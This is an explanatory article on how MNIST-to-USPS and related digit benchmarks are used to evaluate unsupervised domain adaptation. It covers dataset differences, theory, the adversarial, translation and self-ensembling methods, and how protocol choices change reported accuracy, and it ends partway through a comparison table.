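# Digit-classification benchmarks such as MNIST to USPS as evidence for domain adaptation

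## What is being tested when a digit classifier moves from MNIST to USPS?

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with differences between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, a network trained to read digits on census forms makes more mistakes on digits from envelopes. Labelling some envelope digits and retraining would help, but labels cost money. *Unsupervised* domain adaptation tries to avoid that cost by using labelled census digits and unlabelled envelope digits to train a classifier that reads envelopes.

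For more than a decade, researchers have tested new domain adaptation methods on small sets of digit images. In the best-known test, they train a classifier on MNIST, a set of digits that American census staff and school students wrote on forms, and measure its accuracy on USPS, a set of digits from American mail. They have cited good scores on this pair as evidence that a method works, so it matters how the two sets differ and what the score measures.

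### Kinds of shift

A *domain* is a population of data collected in a particular way. The *source* domain has labels for training, and the *target* domain is where the model must work. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

MNIST was built from two sets of digits gathered by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a training set from Census Bureau employees and a test set from high-school students. The employees' digits are much cleaner and easier to recognise, according to *The MNIST Database*, the dataset's web page. The writers were not the only difference, since *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025) notes that NIST also used different methods to cut single digits out of the two groups' forms.

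Two special cases have exact definitions, in which $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the source and target distributions.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of images changes but the correct label for a given image does not, so $p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$ while $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. If everyone in the target domain writes with a thick felt pen, thick strokes become common, but a thick 7 is still a 7. The condition fails if the same image has different labels in the two domains. For example, a vertical stroke with a long flag at the top is a 1 to many European writers and a 7 to most Americans.

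Under *label shift*, the proportions of the classes change, so $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, but the distribution of images within each class stays the same, so $p_S(x \mid y) = p_T(x \mid y)$. For example, a sorting office that starts serving a district whose postcodes begin with 0 gets more zeros, but they look the same as before.

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the learner trains on labeled pairs $(x, y)$ from the source and unlabeled images $x$ from the target, then predicts $y$ for new target images. For MNIST to USPS, the training data can be 60,000 labeled MNIST images and 7,291 unlabeled USPS images, with another 2,007 USPS images for testing.

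The shift from MNIST to USPS changes both how the digits look and how often each one appears. The strokes look different because different people scanned and scaled them. Zeros make up 16% of the USPS training images and eights only 7%, whereas each digit makes up roughly a tenth of MNIST. A reader cannot tell from one accuracy figure which of these differences a method has overcome.

### The digit sets

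Five datasets appear often in these benchmarks. Most of the figures below come from the dataset table in French, Mackiewicz and Fisher (2018), *Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation*. The MNIST-M sizes come from *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

| Dataset | Origin | Training images | Test images | Resolution | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
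| USPS | Handwritten zip codes on US mail | 7,291 | 2,007 | 16×16 | Grey |
| MNIST | NIST forms from census staff and high-school students | 60,000 | 10,000 | 28×28 | Grey |
| SVHN | House numbers in Google Street View | 73,257 | 26,032 | 32×32 | Colour |
| MNIST-M | MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs | 59,001 | 9,001 | 28×28 or 32×32 | Colour |
| Synthetic digits | Numbers in Windows fonts | 479,400 | 9,553 | 32×32 | Colour |

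Sources differ slightly even on these basic facts. MNIST-M images are 32×32 pixels in the 2017 multi-source paper and 28×28 in *Incremental Unsupervised Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2020). The synthetic digits number 500,000 according to their makers, but 488,953 in the table.

The USPS digits are 9,298 handwritten numerals from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*). Postal Service contractors found the zip code on each envelope, converted it to black and white, and cut it into single digits of around 40 by 60 pixels. A linear transformation then shrank each digit to fit a 16×16 image without changing its proportions. Each new pixel combines several original ones, so the result has shades of grey.

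The cutting often went wrong. Neighbouring digits touch, and a 5 may lose a detached top stroke. Le Cun and colleagues warned that the training and test sets both contain many ambiguous, unclassifiable or wrongly labelled images. They traced about half of their own network's test errors to faulty segmentation and another quarter to wrong labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that people recognise essentially every digit in MNIST but find a non-negligible fraction of USPS unreadable. The last few per cent of accuracy on USPS therefore depend partly on damaged images and bad labels, which have nothing to do with a change of domain.

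MNIST's makers processed its digits in a similar way, but with different settings. They shrank each NIST digit to fit a 20×20 box, again keeping its proportions, and then placed it in a 28×28 image with its centre of mass in the middle (*The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*). The training and test sets both include digits written by census staff and students, but no writer appears in both sets. The exact procedure was later lost, and Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt it by trial and refinement to trace each MNIST digit back to its writer.

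Mixing the two populations in MNIST removed the distribution shift in NIST's original split. Domain adaptation researchers then introduced a new shift by pairing MNIST with a different collection.

Part of the new shift comes from framing. A USPS digit is scaled to fill its 16×16 image, whereas an MNIST digit fits a 20×20 box inside a 28×28 image. French and colleagues enlarge the USPS images to 28×28 so that one network can take both, which means a USPS digit can be 28 pixels tall, while an MNIST digit is at most 20. In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues instead placed the 16×16 image inside a 28×28 plane, which leaves the digit smaller than an MNIST digit. A classifier that is sensitive to size would face a different problem in each case, even though the handwriting is the same.

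### One run, from images to a number

French and colleagues report nearly every step of their MNIST to USPS experiment, so it is a good one to follow. They start with the 60,000 labelled MNIST training images and the 7,291 USPS training images, whose labels they set aside. They enlarge the USPS images by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours.

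Training lasts 300 epochs (full passes over MNIST), with batches of 256 images. On MNIST images, the network learns from the true labels. On USPS images, it learns to match the predictions of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights. Images from both datasets undergo random shifts of up to two pixels, a form of *data augmentation* (random changes to training images that leave the label intact).

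The next step is to pick the epoch at which the averaged network is confident about the largest share of USPS images, which requires no USPS labels. The network from that epoch then classifies the 2,007 USPS test images, which were not used in any earlier step. Five runs of the whole procedure give a mean accuracy of 98.13%, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points.

On its own that number says little about adaptation. Two reference points give it a meaning.

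- The *source-only* model has the same network and the same augmentation but trains on MNIST alone. It reaches 95.39% ± 0.93 on the USPS test images.
- The *target-supervised* model trains on the 7,291 USPS images with their labels. It reaches 97.65% ± 0.17.

The *adaptation gain* is the adapted model's accuracy minus the source-only model's, here 2.74 percentage points, or about 55 of the 2,007 test images.

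The adapted model also classifies about ten more digits correctly than the target-supervised one. The supervised model has only 7,291 labelled USPS images to learn from, while the adapted model has 60,000 labelled MNIST digits as well as the unlabelled USPS ones. In the same paper, French and colleagues offer a related explanation for an object-recognition pair, where a small labelled target set limits the supervised model. The target-supervised result on USPS is therefore a useful reference point, but not an upper limit on what an adapted model can achieve.

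Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, had already attached this condition to it. They call the target-supervised model an upper bound on the assumption that target data are abundant and the shift is considerable. They also report how much of the distance between the two reference points a method covers:

$$\text{gap covered} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{source-only}}{\text{target-supervised} - \text{source-only}}$$

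From MNIST to MNIST-M, their method raises accuracy from 57.49% to 81.49%, which covers 57.9% of the gap between the starting accuracy and the 98.91% reached with target supervision. From synthetic digits to SVHN, it raises accuracy from 86.65% to 90.48%, which covers 66.1% of the gap to target supervision at 92.44%. The second result is better by this measure, even though its gain is less than 4 points compared with 24 for the first, because a small gain covers most of a small gap. The run by French and colleagues covers 121% of the gap.

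### How the pair became standard

Researchers in the field were using MNIST and USPS before deep networks became the dominant approach. In *Transfer Feature Learning with Joint Distribution Adaptation*, Long et al. (2013) proposed a method that projects images into fewer dimensions while bringing the two domains' overall and class-by-class distributions closer together. They tested it on four types of image problem, and later authors copied their protocol for the digit task, which used 2,000 images sampled from MNIST and 1,800 from USPS.

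Ganin and Lempitsky contributed a way to build adaptation into the training of a deep network, along with new digit domains to test it on, though they did not use USPS. To make MNIST-M, they computed the absolute difference between the pixels of a colour photograph patch and those of an MNIST digit, $|I^1 - I^2|$, so the digit appears as an inverted region of the photograph. People find these images only slightly harder to read than the originals, but a network trained on plain MNIST gets more than four in ten wrong. Ganin and Lempitsky also made synthetic digits from Windows fonts, varying position, rotation, colours and blur by hand until the images resembled SVHN.

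The choice of pair also mattered in Ganin and Lempitsky's results. Their method raised accuracy from 59.19% to 71.07% when adapting from SVHN to MNIST, but it failed in the opposite direction, where they knew of no other unsupervised method that worked. They attribute the difference to SVHN being more varied, so that a network trained on it already maps the two domains to similar features.

A longer version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), kept the same digit pairs, and other groups also used them. *Domain Separation Networks* (2016) reused them for a new method. The 2017 multi-source paper used one of MNIST, MNIST-M, SVHN and the synthetic digits as the target and trained on the other three.

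By 2016 deep-learning researchers were using the pairing with USPS as well. Liu and Tuzel, for instance, tested CoGAN on it, a method that learns to generate matching images in both domains. In *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) compared their own method, ADDA, with CoGAN and others. They used the sampled protocol from Long et al. for MNIST and USPS, and the full training sets for SVHN to MNIST. From MNIST to USPS, which they called one of the "easier" shifts, ADDA scored 89.4%, against 75.2% for the source-only model. CoGAN had the best score on that shift, 91.2%, but it did not converge from SVHN to MNIST, where ADDA reached 76.0%.

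By then anyone proposing a method had published results to beat, which was a strong reason to run the same test again. The results reported for the same method sometimes differ. Tzeng and colleagues list Ganin and Lempitsky's method at 77.1% accuracy from MNIST to USPS, while French and colleagues list it at 91.1%, a figure they copied from earlier work.

### Present use

Researchers still use the test, though often for a narrower question. In *Target-driven One-Shot Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Davila Carrazco, Kadam and colleagues (2023) examine what a method can do with a single unlabelled target image. Their method reaches 79.45% ± 6.73 accuracy from MNIST to USPS, up from 65.40% for the source-only model.

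Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use MNIST, USPS and SVHN to study scarce target data. They give each method either 100 or 10 unlabelled target images per class. From MNIST to USPS, their best variant scores 95.6% with 100 images per class, compared with 91.1% for the best existing method they test. With 10, the scores are 91.2% and 85.4%. The work is motivated by settings with several source domains, but the digit experiments have only one. They therefore draw ten random subsamples from the source set and treat each as a separate domain, which is a rather weak substitute for ten real ones. Besides digits, they use three benchmarks in which an irrelevant feature, such as the background of a bird photograph, correlates with the label in training.

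The old images are also used outside domain adaptation. The 2025 paper on multi-digit numbers goes back to the individual NIST writers to build harder recognition tests, which makes sense because single MNIST digits are widely considered too easy.

Source-only accuracy from MNIST to USPS varies widely across these papers. It is 63.4% in Kim and colleagues, 65.4% in Davila Carrazco and colleagues, 75.2% in Tzeng and colleagues and 95.4% in the run described above. A method that adds twenty points to one of the lower scores could not add twenty to 95.4%.

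### What authors conclude from the scores

The most modest conclusion is that an adaptation method improves a classifier's performance on the target. Ganin and Lempitsky draw this conclusion for MNIST-M, describing "successful adaptation results". The evidence is the adaptation gain, which is measured against a source-only model and is therefore only as good as that baseline. If the source-only model was weak for an avoidable reason, such as missing augmentation, part of the gain may have been possible without target images.

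Authors usually also claim that their method beats others. Tzeng and colleagues report that ADDA outperformed every competitor in three of four setups, and French and colleagues claim a significant improvement over earlier methods on MNIST and USPS in both directions. Higher accuracy supports such a claim only if the competing methods had the same images, comparable networks and equally careful tuning, and a figure copied from an older table rarely guarantees any of that. The margins can also be small, such as CoGAN's 1.8-point lead over ADDA from MNIST to USPS.

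The most ambitious conclusion is that a method handles domain shift in general. Tzeng and colleagues take their SVHN to MNIST result as a sign of "the potential to generalize to a variety of settings". Digits can supply only a small part of the evidence for such a broad claim, because every pair of datasets shares the same ten simple shapes. Tzeng and colleagues also tested their method, ADDA, on a very different shift, from colour photographs of indoor objects to depth images of them. ADDA raised accuracy from 13.9% to 21.1%, while a model trained with target labels reached 46.8%.

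## How do adaptation methods work, and why do digits suit them?

Researchers who adapt a network to USPS have no USPS labels during training, so they cannot count its mistakes there and must minimise something they can compute from unlabelled images. Adversarial methods make the network's features look the same in both domains, translation methods redraw images from one domain in the style of the other, and self-ensembling trains the network to give consistent predictions on target images. All three can fail badly without any sign of it in the unlabelled data. This risk is small with MNIST and USPS, more because of the images than the methods.

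### A bound on the target error

Much of this work builds on a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for problems with two classes, such as telling 3s from 8s. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of classifiers, for example all those that one network can compute with different weights. For every classifier $h$ in the set,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

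- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ are the target error and the source error, the probabilities that $h$ misclassifies an image from each domain.
- $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the *divergence* between the domains. Take any two classifiers in the set and compare how often they disagree on source images with how often they disagree on target images. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs: $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h,h'} \left| \Pr_S[h \neq h'] - \Pr_T[h \neq h'] \right|$.
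- $\lambda$ is the *joint error*, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the set achieves: $\lambda = \min_{h'} \left[ \varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h') \right]$.

The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. This term shrinks as the number of images grows.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If $h$ misclassifies a target image, then either $h^*$ misclassifies it too or the two classifiers disagree on it. By definition, they disagree on target images at most $\tfrac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on source images. They can disagree on a source image only if one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these facts gives the bound.

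In an example with invented numbers, a classifier trained on MNIST gets 2% of MNIST images wrong. The two classifiers whose disagreement changes most between the domains disagree on 5% of MNIST images and 13% of USPS images, so half the divergence is 0.08. The single classifier with the lowest combined error gets 1% of MNIST images and 3% of USPS images wrong, so $\lambda = 0.04$. The trained classifier's error on USPS is then at most $0.02 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.14$. If an adaptation method reduces the 0.08 to 0.01 and changes nothing else, the limit falls to 0.07.

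The divergence is useful because researchers can estimate it without target labels. They train a *domain classifier* to tell source images from target images and measure its error $e$ on held-out images. The usual estimate of the distance between the domains is $2(1-2e)$. If the domain classifier does no better than chance, $e = 0.5$ and the distance is 0. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and perfect separation gives 2. Ganin and Lempitsky show that the best domain classifier gives an upper limit on the divergence, provided it is flexible enough to represent the disagreements between any two label classifiers.

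The bound is often too loose to predict accuracy. On raw pixels, a domain classifier could probably separate MNIST from enlarged USPS images almost perfectly by checking for a black margin. Half the estimated divergence would then be close to 1, and the bound would allow any target error, even though a source-only model can classify 95% of USPS images correctly. The theorem has mattered more as a guide to designing methods that look for features with which the source error and the divergence are both small. These methods have to assume that the joint error, which nobody can compute without target labels, is small as well.

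### Adversarial alignment

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* turns an earlier version of the bound into a training method. The network has three parts. A feature extractor $F$ turns an image into a vector of numbers, a label predictor $C$ turns the vector into probabilities for the ten digits, and a domain classifier $D$ gives the probability that the vector came from the source. There are two losses:

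$$L_{\text{label}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S} \log C_y(F(x))$$

$$L_{\text{domain}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S} \log D(F(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T} \log\left(1 - D(F(x))\right)$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is small when the network classifies labelled source images well, and $L_{\text{domain}}$ is small when the domain classifier tells the domains apart. Training looks for a solution to

$$\min_{F,\,C}\; \max_{D}\;\; L_{\text{label}} - w\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

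where $w$ sets the strength of adaptation. Because $L_{\text{domain}}$ has a minus sign, the domain classifier is trained to make it small and the feature extractor to make it large. The method is called adversarial because these two parts of the network pull against each other.

One training step in Ganin and Lempitsky's version goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 128 images, half from each domain, and compute their features.
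2. Predict digits for the source images and domains for all the images.
3. Update the label predictor and the domain classifier by ordinary gradient descent, each on its own loss.
4. Update the feature extractor with the gradients from both. A *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier leaves the features unchanged on the way forward but multiplies the gradient by $-w$ on the way back.

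The feature extractor therefore learns features that help classify digits but make the domain classifier less accurate. Standard training software can run the procedure as if it were minimising a single loss.

Early in training, the domain classifier is poor and its gradients are mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise $w$ gradually from 0 to 1 using $w = 2/(1+e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

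*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a toy problem. The source data are 300 labelled points in two interlocking crescents, one per class, and the target data are unlabelled points in the same shape rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network learns a boundary that fits the source but cuts through part of the rotated crescents. The adversarial network learns features in which target points are mixed evenly among source points, and its boundary classifies every point in both domains correctly.

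ADDA, the method of Tzeng and colleagues, splits the work into stages and uses a separate feature extractor, or encoder, for each domain.

1. Train a source encoder $M_S$ and a classifier $C$ on labelled source images, then freeze both.
2. Copy the weights of $M_S$ into a new target encoder $M_T$.
3. Train a domain discriminator $D$ to tell source features $M_S(x)$ from target features $M_T(x)$. In alternation, train $M_T$ to produce features that the discriminator takes for source features, by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim T} \log D(M_T(x))$.
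4. At test time, pass each target image through $M_T$ and then through the source classifier $C$.

The loss in stage 3 differs slightly from gradient reversal, which for target images amounts to minimising $\log(1 - D)$. Tzeng and colleagues point out that the discriminator quickly learns to tell source from target, and the reversed gradient then vanishes. If $D$ gives a target image only a 1% chance of being from the source, the gradient of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the discriminator's final score (before conversion into a probability) has size 0.01, while that of $-\log D$ has size 0.99. The ADDA loss therefore has its largest gradient when target features are easiest to distinguish from source features.

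Separate encoders let the network handle low-level differences, such as blur, differently in each domain, but the target encoder is trained without labels. Tzeng and colleagues warn that it can quickly reach a degenerate solution without careful initialisation, so they start it from the source encoder's weights. Only these initial weights link a USPS 3 to an MNIST 3, because nothing in the stage 3 loss requires the two to match.

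### Matched features with swapped classes

Every method that only matches distributions has this gap. The loss on labelled source images rules out some bad solutions, such as an encoder that maps every image to the same vector, which makes the domains identical but the digits impossible to classify. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case that this loss does not rule out, in which the features match perfectly, the source error is zero, and every target prediction is wrong.

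Their inputs are single numbers. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2.

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source input | −1 to −½ | −½ to 0 |
| Target input | 1½ to 2 | 1 to 1½ |
| Source feature (input + 1) | 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 |
| Target feature (input − 1) | ½ to 1 | 0 to ½ |

On the original inputs, a classifier that predicts class 1 between −½ and 1½ makes no mistakes in either domain, so the joint error is 0. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the classes are now reversed, so a feature of 0.7 means class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. Any classifier that is right about a feature in one domain is wrong about it in the other. Its source and target errors therefore sum to 1,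 and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target.

The example is consistent with the bound, because alignment reduced the divergence to 0 but raised the joint error from 0 to 1. The original problem satisfies covariate shift, since no input has different labels in the two domains. The labels conflict only after encoding, because the encoder gives the same feature to inputs from different classes.

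The same thing could happen with digits. Suppose that every digit is equally common and that the encoder turns each class into one tight cluster. There are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to align the ten target clusters with the ten source clusters. The domain classifier does no better than chance in any of them, but only one aligns every target cluster with the source cluster for the same digit.

More unlabelled data cannot settle which of these has happened either. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that, if the domains do not overlap and no further assumptions hold, the observed data cannot distinguish a successful adaptation from one with the highest possible target error. When Zhao and colleagues ran gradient reversal on pairs of digit sets, target accuracy peaked within ten iterations and then slowly fell while source accuracy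 kept rising. They link the decline to unequal class proportions.

### Translating images between domains

Translation methods match the images themselves. A *generator* network redraws each MNIST image in the style of USPS, and a classifier trains on the redrawn images with their original MNIST labels. The generator learns the style by training against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish redrawn images from real USPS images. As with feature matching, this training doesn't require the digit to stay the same, so the generator could turn every 4 into a realistic USPS 9 that is still labeled 4.

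Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2017), in *CyCADA*, add a constraint called *cycle consistency*, which they take from CycleGAN, a method for tasks such as turning photographs of horses into zebras. They train a second generator in the opposite direction and penalise any difference between an image and its round-trip copy:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim S} \left\| G_{T \to S}(G_{S \to T}(x)) - x \right\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T} \left\| G_{S \to T}(G_{T \to S}(x)) - x \right\|_1$$

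Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The penalty rules out a generator that draws the same USPS digit for every input, because the original could not be recovered from that digit. It does not rule out a generator that consistently swaps digits. Murez, Kolouri and colleagues (2017), in *Image to Image Translation for Domain Adaptation*, note that a 2 may become an 8 in translation and a 2 again when translated back. The original is then recovered perfectly, but the translated image has the wrong label.

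Murez and colleagues tried to prevent this with a loss that penalises the network if it does not assign the translated image its original label. They dropped the loss for digits because it did not help, which they attribute to how easy such permutations are to learn. Their classifier trains alongside the generators, so it can presumably learn to label a 2 that has been translated into an 8 as a 2.

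Hoffman and colleagues prevent the classifier from adjusting in this way by training it on source images and then freezing it. They penalise the generators whenever it assigns different classes to an image before and after translation, and call this penalty a *semantic* loss. Once the generators are trained, they train a new classifier on the translated images with their original labels, then use a final round of adversarial training to align its features with those of real target images.

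Their tests from SVHN (the house numbers) to MNIST show what each part contributes. Without the semantic loss, training diverged and digits often changed at random. In some cases a house number became a convincing MNIST image of a different digit and then returned to its original form, which satisfied both the style loss and the cycle loss. With the semantic loss but no cycle loss, some digits still changed, because the frozen classifier makes mistakes on images in the new style. *Class Distribution Alignment for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports similar errors from SBADA, another translation method, which often turned a 4 from SVHN into a 6 and a 1 into a 9.

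Translation does let people see these failures. Hoffman and colleagues recommend looking at the translated images as a sanity check, which is impossible with a vector of features.

### Self-ensembling

French and colleagues use neither a discriminator nor a generator. The run described in the previous section has two copies of one network, a *student* and a *teacher*. Only the student learns by gradient descent. After each training step $i$, the teacher's weights $t$ move slightly towards the student's weights $s$:

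$$t_i = 0.99\, t_{i-1} + 0.01\, s_i$$

If a weight is 0.50 in the teacher and 0.60 in the student, the teacher's new value is 0.501. The influence of the teacher's old weights takes 69 steps to halve, so a few bad batches hardly affect the teacher.

The student has two losses. On source images it is the usual classification loss with the true labels. On target images it is a *consistency loss*, the mean squared difference between the student's class probabilities $z$ and the teacher's $\tilde{z}$:

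$$L = L_{\text{label}} + 3 \cdot \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[ \mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_j \tilde{z}_j \ge 0.968\right] \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} (z_j - \tilde{z}_j)^2 \right]$$

The student and teacher networks receive the same image with different random shifts, noise and dropout (randomly switching off units in the network). Suppose the teacher assigns a USPS image a 98% chance of being a 7 and a 2% chance of being a 1, while the student, given a shifted copy, assigns 70% and 30%. The squared differences sum to 0.157, an average of 0.016 over the ten classes, and the student's next update moves its prediction towards the teacher's.

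The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the teacher's highest probability is at least 0.968 and 0 otherwise, so an image for which that probability is 0.9 has no effect. French and colleagues found this threshold by a parameter search. They suggest it works as a filter because confident predictions are more often correct. It slightly lowers accuracy between MNIST and USPS, but they recommend it because it makes training more stable on harder pairs.

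The method spreads labels from easy images to harder ones. USPS digits that resemble MNIST digits get confident and mostly correct predictions at the start. As the student learns to give the same answers for shifted and noisy copies of an image, its predictions on slightly stranger digits improve too, and some of these predictions then pass the threshold.

*Batch normalisation* can also provide a simple form of alignment. It rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread across each batch of images. French and colleagues process source and target batches separately, so the network rescales each domain by its own statistics, which largely removes differences in overall brightness or contrast.

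Self-ensembling fails if the teacher's confident predictions are wrong, because the student copies the errors and passes them back to the teacher. In adaptation from MNIST to SVHN, the error on SVHN fell at first and then rose to high values. French and colleagues recorded the predictions after each epoch and found that the network labelled most house numbers as 1, the most common digit in SVHN. It had learned to distinguish MNIST from SVHN instead of distinguishing digits. The student's and teacher's predictions match perfectly in that state, so the consistency loss does not correct it. They added a penalty for predictions that are spread unevenly over the ten classes, which works only if the target classes are fairly balanced.

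### Why MNIST and USPS are a favourable pair

Each family of methods needs a roughly correct match between source and target classes before adaptation starts, which MNIST and USPS have. Adversarial training moves target features towards nearby source features, the semantic loss depends on a source classifier that works on target-style images, and self-ensembling depends on confident predictions that are mostly right.

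MNIST and USPS contain the same ten classes, so every USPS image belongs to one of the MNIST classes. The class proportions are similar, though not equal, so an encoder can bring the two sets of features close together without mixing many digits of different classes.

The images also look alike. Both datasets show a single white digit on a plain black background, scaled to a standard size and placed near the middle. A source-only model already classifies most USPS digits correctly, so adaptation only has to move the rest a short way across the classifier's boundaries. To swap the 3s and the 8s, an encoder would have to move thousands of images past positions that already fit them. Hoffman and colleagues describe the shift between MNIST and USPS as small and find that translating the images is nearly enough on its own to close it. French and colleagues also credit the similarity of the datasets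 for their basic method's strong results on this pair.

Finally, one classifier can do well on both sets, so the joint error $\lambda$ is low. Networks that French and colleagues trained with labels misclassify 0.4% of MNIST test images and 2.4% of USPS test images. If a single network could match both results, $\lambda$ would be at most about 0.03. Such a network is plausible because people in the United States wrote the digits in both sets, and they mostly write 1 and 7 the same way.

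Adapting from MNIST to SVHN keeps the ten classes but loses most of these advantages. SVHN's house numbers vary in size and colour, have cluttered backgrounds, and can be dark on light as well as light on dark. A model trained on MNIST alone classifies only about one in four of them correctly. Gradient reversal failed on this pair, and self-ensembling collapsed.

French and colleagues eventually got self-ensembling to work from MNIST to SVHN by changing the MNIST images by hand. They turned some into negatives and varied the brightness and contrast of others until the range resembled that of SVHN. They conclude that effective adaptation first aligns the two distributions and then refines the match, and that self-ensembling suits the second step. The people who prepared the MNIST and USPS digits decades earlier had already done most of the alignment by cropping, scaling and centring them.

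## How do dataset size and image resolution change the score?

Papers that report accuracy from MNIST to USPS can use 2,000 labelled MNIST digits or 60,000, and images of 16×16, 28×28 or 32×32 pixels. In four papers that report results for both sample sizes, the larger one adds 3 to 12 points to the source-only model's accuracy and usually 2 to 4 points to the adapted model's. Many published methods differ by less than that. Small differences are also hard to measure reliably because the USPS test set has only 2,007 images, some of them unreadable.

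### The sampled and full protocols

The sampled protocol of Long et al. uses 2,000 MNIST images and 1,800 USPS images. Random draws of those sizes contain about 200 examples of each MNIST digit but only about 130 USPS eights, because eights are rare in USPS.

The full protocol uses the whole training sets, but researchers divide them differently. French and colleagues use all 60,000 MNIST and all 7,291 USPS training images, as does *Generate To Adapt* (Sankaranarayanan, Balaji and colleagues, 2017). *Unsupervised Pixel-Level Domain Adaptation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Bousmalis, Silberman and colleagues, 2016) trains on 50,000 MNIST images and holds back the other 10,000 to validate its source-only model. It also splits the USPS training images into 6,562 for adaptation and 729 for validation. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Volpi, Morerio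 and colleagues, 2017) adopts the same split but leaves the 729 images unused. Leaving out these images probably matters little compared with the thirtyfold increase from 2,000 labelled digits to 60,000.

Researchers also differ in which images they score. In the full protocol, they usually adapt on USPS training images and score the 2,007 test images, which are new to the network. It is less clear which images they score in the sampled protocol. In *Beyond Sharing Weights for Deep Domain Adaptation*, Rozantsev, Salzmann and Fua (2016) use the 1,800 USPS images as the target domain and mention no other test images, so they presumably score the images they adapt on. Tzeng and colleagues do not say which USPS images they score.

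For adaptation from SVHN to MNIST, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues state that they adapt on the 60,000 unlabelled MNIST training images and measure accuracy on those same images. Volpi and colleagues instead measure it on the separate MNIST test set.

Testing a method on the same images it adapted to is legitimate, because the method never uses their labels. But the score only measures how well the method labels those images, and the classifier may do worse on new ones. Self-ensembling, for example, trains the network to give consistent answers on those same images.

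Unclear scoring can also affect the target-supervised accuracies used as reference points. Volpi and colleagues list 99.9% on USPS under both protocols. In another table, their classifier trained on USPS classifies 98.0% of the USPS test images correctly, and the target-supervised models of Bousmalis and colleagues and French and colleagues reach between 96.5% and 97.8%. The 99.9% may be an accuracy on training images, since a network can easily score that high on images whose labels it has memorised.

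### The same method under both protocols

Four papers run their own methods from MNIST to USPS under both protocols.

- G2A, by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, trains an image generator on the network's features. It adjusts the features of USPS images until the generator turns them into convincing MNIST-style images.
- MCD comes from Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Two classifiers learn to disagree as much as possible on target images while classifying source images correctly, and the feature extractor then learns to bring their answers together.
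- LS-ADDA is a version of ADDA with a squared-error loss, which Volpi and colleagues built as a baseline. Their DI uses one encoder for both domains, and their DIFA also trains against artificially generated source features.
- DIAL comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Domain-Invariant Adversarial Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaption*. It pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its class, and for target images it uses the network's own confident predictions in place of labels.

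The table gives accuracies on USPS in per cent, and gains in percentage points.

| Method | Source-only, sampled | Source-only, full | Adapted, sampled | Adapted, full | Gain, sampled | Gain, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2A | 75.2 | 79.1 | 92.8 | 95.3 | 17.6 | 16.2 |
| MCD | 76.7 | 79.4 | 94.2 | 96.5 | 17.5 | 17.1 |
| LS-ADDA | 72.3 | 79.7 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 19.1 | 11.5 |
| DI | 72.3 | 79.7 | 91.4 | 95.4 | 19.1 | 15.7 |
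| DIFA | 72.3 | 79.7 | 92.3 | 96.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| DIAL | 74.6 | 86.3 | 95.0 | 97.1 | 20.4 | 10.7 |

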